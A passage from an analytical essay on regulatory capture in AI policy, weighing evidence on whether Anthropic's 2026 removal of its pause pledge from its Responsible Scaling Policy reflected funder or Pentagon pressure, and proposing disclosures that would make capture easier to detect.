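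A company can also give through an affiliate. When the oil company Chevron gave $2.5 million to a super PAC in 2012, it argued that a subsidiary held the federal contracts, and the Federal Election Commission accepted that argument.

A contractor may also give money to nonprofit groups for research and general advocacy, as long as the money has no electoral purpose. Anthropic had a Pentagon agreement when it made its first gift to Public First Action, on the condition that the group not spend the money on elections. That condition would have helped keep the gift legal, whether or not that was its purpose. Nonprofit groups also make the industry's total political spending impossible to calculate. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs* (2026) notes that they conceal their funders, so the full corporate total is unknown and must be higher than the reported one.

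### Influence through information

Officials may depend on AI companies more for knowledge than for money. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences policy in the United States. Fifteen named agenda-setting, which means influencing which questions policymakers take up. Thirteen named advocacy, the category closest to ordinary lobbying. Ten named the capture of academic research, and nine named the management of information. Seven named influence through the media, and seven named influence through the status that industry figures have among officials. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily.

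The experts were describing AI policy before Leading the Future existed, when companies already had influence without super PACs. A developer that explains a model's risks to officials can shape their view of the problem without offering them anything. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and finding independent funding for people who work on AI. The White House accord, by comparison, relies on companies to bring in their own auditors.

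But the interviews can't show how often these attempts at influence succeed. Of the 17 experts interviewed, 15 named agenda-setting, so the belief is common in this group, whose members may well read the same articles and know each other. A channel that is easy to notice will also get more mentions than one that works in private.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 patterns of corporate capture from earlier research and media reports. They then looked for these patterns in 100 articles published around four events: the final negotiations on the European Union's AI Act, and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases. The most common kinds were "narrative capture", such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and "elusion of law", which covers violations and contentious readings of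 privacy, copyright and other laws.

The list helps show where to look, but most of the cases on it are not regulatory capture. A company that breaks copyright law, for example, hasn't changed the law. Companies that complain about red tape are trying to change rules, but they may be right, and officials may ignore them. Press reports rarely establish that a company's action changed a rule or that the change harmed the public. They also reflect what journalists cover, and summits attract more reporters than committee drafting sessions.

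### Capture as an accusation

Opponents of regulation also complain about capture. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The theory behind this accusation is respectable. Stigler listed barriers against new competitors among the favours an industry seeks from the state, and a large developer can afford safety tests that might ruin a small one. Anthropic could profit from stricter rules even if it sincerely believes in them.

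But the accusation is no reason to reject a rule. American bans on selling alcohol pleased both Baptists, who disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers, who profited from illegal sales, but those profits are not evidence of whether the bans were good policy. A critic would need to show that a particular AI law shuts out small companies. The RAISE Act is a poor example of such a law because it applies only to large developers.

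Leading the Future's donors also have a financial interest, because they have invested heavily in AI companies and would gain from lighter regulation. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried most about missing or weak rules. If a financial interest discredits Anthropic's support for regulation, it should equally discredit Andreessen Horowitz's opposition. The donations from OpenAI's employees are harder to explain by self-interest, because these employees gave money to oppose a group that their company's president was funding.

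The rivalry between the networks gives officials some protection. A legislator who angers one network can hope for help from the other, and Donalds received support from both. But this protection applies only where the donors disagree, such as on whether states may regulate AI. Both networks depend largely on people who made their money in technology and want the AI industry to grow. A legislator who wanted to stop the development of more powerful models would probably get no money from either.

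## How to detect capture

Few accusations of capture in AI policy come with the evidence that Carpenter and Moss would ask for. They think scholars and journalists diagnose capture far too readily, and they want anyone who alleges it to do three things:

- give an account of the public interest that others could show to be mistaken
- show that the rule moved away from that interest and towards the industry's
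- show that the industry acted deliberately to bring this about, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change

Without a definition of the public interest, a critic can call any change capture. Carpenter and Moss don't prescribe one. Some people would define it by what voters and their representatives have repeatedly chosen, and others by weighing costs and benefits. The critic only has to choose a definition and defend it, so that readers can challenge it.

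Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll, who pointed out that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners will almost always find some. They compare the problem to a murder case in which a son argued bitterly with his father days before the father was killed. The argument makes the son a suspect, but it isn't enough to convict him. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once decided which airlines could enter the market, is the American case that comes closest to meeting their standard. Even there, they think it is hard to prove that the airlines caused the board's decisions.

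Carpenter and Moss accept that a standard this strict will miss some real cases, but they think false alarms are far more common. The standard is sensible for scholars, who can leave a question open. A government deciding whether to rely on a developer's safety commitment can't wait for proof of intent, and may reasonably act on a much lower probability of capture.

Proof of capture does not establish whether the capture is strong, meaning the public is worse off than with no rule, or weak, meaning the public is still better off with the rule. The rule-maker's intent does not affect this distinction. If a company wrote a safety policy purely to please an investor, the capture would be weak as long as the policy left the public safer than having none.

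Older theories dealt mainly with rules that firms had obtained to keep out competitors. According to Carpenter and Moss, much of the recent discussion concerns firms weakening rules, which they call corrosive capture. A patron that captured a safety commitment would almost always weaken it. Abolishing the commitment, as critics of public agencies often recommend for captured rules, would give the patron what it wanted.

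### Six kinds of evidence

An outsider can identify which funders have leverage by adding up what each supplies and estimating how quickly the organisation could replace it. The result depends on which kinds of support one counts. The Berlusconi family, for example, provides about a tenth of Forza Italia's income but holds 95% of its debt. Low figures can also mislead. Gujarat's auditors earned little from any single factory, and Google gave up its weapons pledge when it had almost no military revenue. Dependence gives an organisation a motive to favour a funder but does not prove that it has done so.

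Comparing successive versions of a commitment shows whether the rule has changed. A redline, which marks every insertion and deletion, makes small changes easy to find but is much less useful after a complete rewrite. Comparing versions also doesn't reveal changes in how a company applies the same wording, or contract terms that are unpublished, such as parts of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon.

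People often first suspect capture because of timing. If a developer loosens a commitment soon after a funder objects to it, the objection may have caused the change. But companies can spend months drafting a policy, so the change may have been underway before the objection. And a large developer receives so many demands that almost any change will come soon after one of them. Capture is also harder to detect from timing when a company gives way slowly, because this leaves no obvious pattern.

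Comparing organisations with different funders comes closest to the natural experiments in Brazil and Colombia. Those studies covered hundreds of candidates or towns, but only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models, and they differ in their founders, products and legal form as well as their funders. Some share funders, such as Microsoft. Developers also react to one another, as they did over the Pentagon's terms, so pressure on one can change another's rules.

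Internal documents that courts release can reveal intent, which is the hardest part of the standard to prove. But a document may show only what one person thought. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission because he expected it to increasingly take the railways' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted his letter ever since as evidence that the railways captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter only records a prediction by someone who may have had an interest in the matter. The Microsoft meeting notes with the phrase "we are effectively owning" have the same limitation.

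Court documents also come from disputes that someone had the money and motive to pursue. Musk's lawsuit made internal OpenAI documents public, but no comparable lawsuit has revealed documents about Anthropic's dealings with its investors. Each side quotes the documents that help its case, and people who expect a lawsuit write less down.

Tracing personnel can show how a funder's views reached the people who write the rules. Forza Italia's first organisers, for example, came from Berlusconi's advertising company. When a regulator leaves for a job in the industry, the job can look like a reward. Carpenter and Moss mention a telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in decisions that favoured the industry and took a senior job at a regulated company just over a year later. They consider capture plausible in such cases but unproven. Someone who already agrees with an industry may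 both vote in its favour and want to work in it.

People can also absorb an industry's assumptions without changing jobs or noticing. James Kwak calls this cultural capture in a book edited by Carpenter and Moss, who would accept the label only if firms had deliberately shaped those assumptions for their own benefit and at the public's expense.

### Rules that nobody demanded or wrote

Most of these methods fail to detect anticipatory compliance, because the funder makes no demand, there may be no earlier version of the rule to compare, and nobody needs to change jobs.

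Two methods still help a little. Measuring dependence shows where anticipatory compliance is likely, and comparing organisations can reveal that one lacks a rule its rivals have. But such a gap has many possible causes. For example, xAI has no known limit on military use, and an outsider can't tell whether it avoided one to please the Pentagon or never wanted one.

The most direct evidence would be a rule that someone proposed and managers rejected. Alex Turner's 25-page proposal for Google's military contracts is a rare example that became public, because Turner resigned and wrote about it. Most employees whose ideas aren't adopted keep their jobs and say nothing. Even Turner's account shows only that Google didn't act on the proposal, not that it feared the Pentagon's reaction.

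### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It promised to have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), for any model capable enough to be dangerous in a specified way, such as by helping people make biological weapons. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic had to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

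Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without the pledge to pause. The same day, Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum over military use. CNN's Duffy and Eadicicco (2026) reported both events in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* and wrote that it wasn't clear whether they were connected.

The main differences appear in the new text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and in the comparison by Williams and Freund.

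| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready for a more capable model | Pause training and deployment | No general duty to pause |
| Rivals with weaker safeguards | Anthropic might lower its own, under an escape clause | Anthropic starts lower, and does more if rivals do or if it has a clear lead |
| Security against theft by foreign states | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
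| ASL-3 safeguards, already in place | Required | Still required |
| Published assessment of overall risk | No regular report | A report every three to six months |
| Plans for future safeguards | Loosely defined higher levels | A detailed public roadmap that isn't binding |

Anthropic kept a duty to delay in two situations. One is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The other is when it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. Anthropic judges for itself whether either situation has arisen. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expects this duty to do little good or harm as written.

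The old pledge was also weaker than many people thought. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened this exception to cover a rival about to pass one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. An outsider who compared only the last two versions would therefore miss an important loosening made 16 months earlier.

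Anthropic had loosened other parts too. In October 2024 it doubled the longest interval between full assessments from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 security standard, it removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers the standard had to stop. Anthropic said these insiders added little to the risks in question. Karnofsky writes that stopping technically skilled employees would have been unrealistic in the time available. No funder is known to have asked for this change, and the approaching deadline can explain it. A company can therefore loosen a rule just before it becomes burdensome, even if no outside interest has captured the rule.

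Outsiders had to work out most of the 2026 changes themselves. Anthropic provides redlines for version 2.2 and for its April and May 2026 updates, but not for version 3.0.

### Did the policy move away from the public interest?

Whether Anthropic's new safety policy is a retreat depends on how one judges such a policy. Anthropic had described the earlier policy as a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Judged against that promise, the new policy is a clear retreat, because Anthropic may now proceed when its own models are too risky.

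Anthropic now argues that the public interest lies in reducing the total risk from all developers. It says that if it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and it would lose the ability to do useful safety research. This is a serious argument, but Anthropic adopted it when the old measure was becoming expensive to meet. Outsiders should be wary of letting a company choose a new measure at that point.

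The argument is at least falsifiable, as Carpenter and Moss's standard requires. It depends partly on how governments and rivals would respond to a pause. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible warning and might have led others to act. Karnofsky expects that, in today's politics, a pause would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff. He sees a wide grey zone in which a developer can no longer show that its models are safe but can't convince others that they are dangerous. His example is biological risk. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low, and nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

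Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first and became more positive as they studied it. They prefer an honest statement of what Anthropic will do to a promise it would probably have broken. But they list promises that Anthropic could easily have made and didn't, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability. Comparing the old and new versions would not reveal these omissions, because neither version included the promises.

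### Who wanted the change?

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement: its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had passed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

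Karnofsky puts more weight on flaws in the old policy. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been "extremely damaging to the company", because Anthropic would then have had to pause or slow down. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models were below those thresholds. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions, and he doesn't attribute the pressure to a funder. But his account describes how a company can come to apply a rule more leniently without changing its text, which a comparison of versions would miss. It is also a good argument for changing the rule, since a company will be slow to reach a finding that would do it serious damage.

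The drafting dates make it less likely that the Pentagon caused the change. Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the change in February, five months before Anthropic won its military agreement and a year before the ultimatum. In addition, Hegseth's demand concerned surveillance and autonomous weapons, and no public evidence shows that he asked Anthropic to drop the pause. Two days later, Anthropic refused his demand. A company that wanted to appease him would more likely have given up its restriction on one of those uses.

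Clubic's *Claude sans garde-fou* is more suspicious. It reports that an inside source told CNN the change had nothing to do with the Pentagon talks, but points out that Kaplan's argument resembled the Pentagon's case for following OpenAI and xAI. The resemblance is real, though almost anyone who wants a company to loosen a rule will mention its competitors. The government may have had a broader influence, since Anthropic cited the political climate.

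Investors and suppliers had a stronger interest in the change, because Anthropic's computing commitments would have been much riskier for a company that might have to stop training. But there is no public evidence that an investor or supplier asked for it, and a fast-growing company would have needed the computing anyway.

According to Karnofsky, if Anthropic had kept its pledge and paused, some companies not far behind would have treated the pause as an opportunity. Competitors stood to gain from the pledge, so they had no reason to press Anthropic to drop it. Their progress still made the pledge harder to keep, but Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture excludes ordinary competition because it is not an attempt to change someone else's rule.

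Karnofsky's career shows how personnel evidence can mislead. He joined OpenAI's board to make it more careful, and in 2023 he helped the evaluator METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies. Someone who knew only this would have expected him to make Anthropic's policy stricter. He may have learned from the policy's failures, as he says, or working at Anthropic may have changed how he saw the problem, and his career doesn't show which.

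### OpenAI's and Google's frameworks

OpenAI and Google had already made some of their safeguards depend on what rivals did. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, to say it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

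Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025, the same month Google withdrew its weapons pledge. It presented some safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry, saying they would benefit society much less if only one company adopted them. Anthropic made nearly the same distinction a year later. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

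OpenAI relied heavily on Microsoft and SoftBank, and Anthropic on Amazon and Google, while Google can pay for AI out of its advertising revenue. Because all three made similar changes despite their different funding, competition is a better explanation than pressure from any particular funder. The comparison is weak, though, because it covers only three companies and they copy one another. Anthropic says its original policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write theirs, and exceptions based on what rivals do may have spread in the same way.

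An outsider could detect some of these adjustments more easily than others. OpenAI has promised to announce when it lowers a requirement because of a rival. If it keeps that promise, people can check whether the rival did what OpenAI claims. A safeguard that Google has only recommended can go unimplemented without any announcement.

### How much the timing proves

Some invented numbers show how little the date of Anthropic's change proves by itself. Imagine 100 policy changes, 20 of which a government customer brought about. Suppose that 60% of those 20 came within a month of a demand from the government, compared with 30% of the other 80. That makes 12 captured changes and 24 uncaptured ones near a demand. If all we know about a change is that it came near a demand, the chance that the government caused it is

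12 / (12 + 24) = 33%

The timing was twice as likely under capture as without it, which raised the probability of capture only from 20% to 33%. To raise it from 20% to 90%, the timing would have to be 36 times as likely under capture.

Even a factor of two may be too high here. Anthropic was in dispute with the Pentagon from the autumn of 2025 and issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, so any of them would have appeared near some event in the dispute. The exact coincidence on 24 February is more striking, but a meeting that day could only have affected when Anthropic released the text, because the text took a year to prepare.

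If a change already under way a year before the ultimatum is three times as likely without capture as with it, the drafting dates lower the probability of capture from 33% to 14%, which is less than before we considered any evidence. However, the dates come from Karnofsky, who works for Anthropic and defends the change. If we trust his account less and treat this evidence as only one and a half times as likely without capture, the probability falls only to 25%. Dated drafts that an outsider could inspect would largely remove the doubt about the dates.

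The public evidence therefore doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture by the Pentagon or by investors. Anthropic did retreat from its original stated purpose, but the best explanation is that its managers thought the old pledge was unwise and put the company at too great a disadvantage in a competitive industry. If documents later showed that an investor had demanded the change, the case would probably be one of weak capture, because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and began to publish more about its risks.

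Anthropic's later conduct also bears on whether the pledge mattered. On 30 November 2026, 11 days after its shares began trading, Dario Amodei announced that the company would delay its latest model another six weeks to improve its safeguards. Anthropic also limited its employees' use of the model, and Amodei said it might extend the delay in January, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Shareholders evidently hadn't ruled out every costly delay, and Anthropic was able to order this one without the old pledge.

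But holding back a finished model for six weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than halting training for a year, which the old pledge might have required. Johnson reports that Amodei favours a law under which a federal body could order pauses in training, and that he suggested Anthropic wouldn't pause alone while competitors overtook it. This is consistent with the reasons Anthropic gave in February. The delay is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if a pause threatened its position in the industry.

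### Disclosures that would help

Anthropic already has some of the procedures needed to detect capture. A designated officer reviews its major contracts for consistency with the policy, and about once a year an outside firm is supposed to check whether the company has followed the main procedures. The same firm could check a confidential record of funders' requests and publish a summary. But Anthropic currently allows itself to redact risk reports to meet contractual obligations to third parties, so a contract with a funder could require it to withhold evidence of that funder's influence from the public.

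Developers would make capture easier to detect if they disclosed:

- a redline of every new version of a safety commitment, including complete rewrites, with the date on which work on each major change began
- requests from investors, customers and officials to change a commitment, including requests the developer refused
- every source of more than 5% of its income, capital or computing, and any contract term that affects its safety policy
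- safety rules that staff formally proposed and managers rejected, with the reasons
- the previous employers and financial interests of the people who draft and approve the policy
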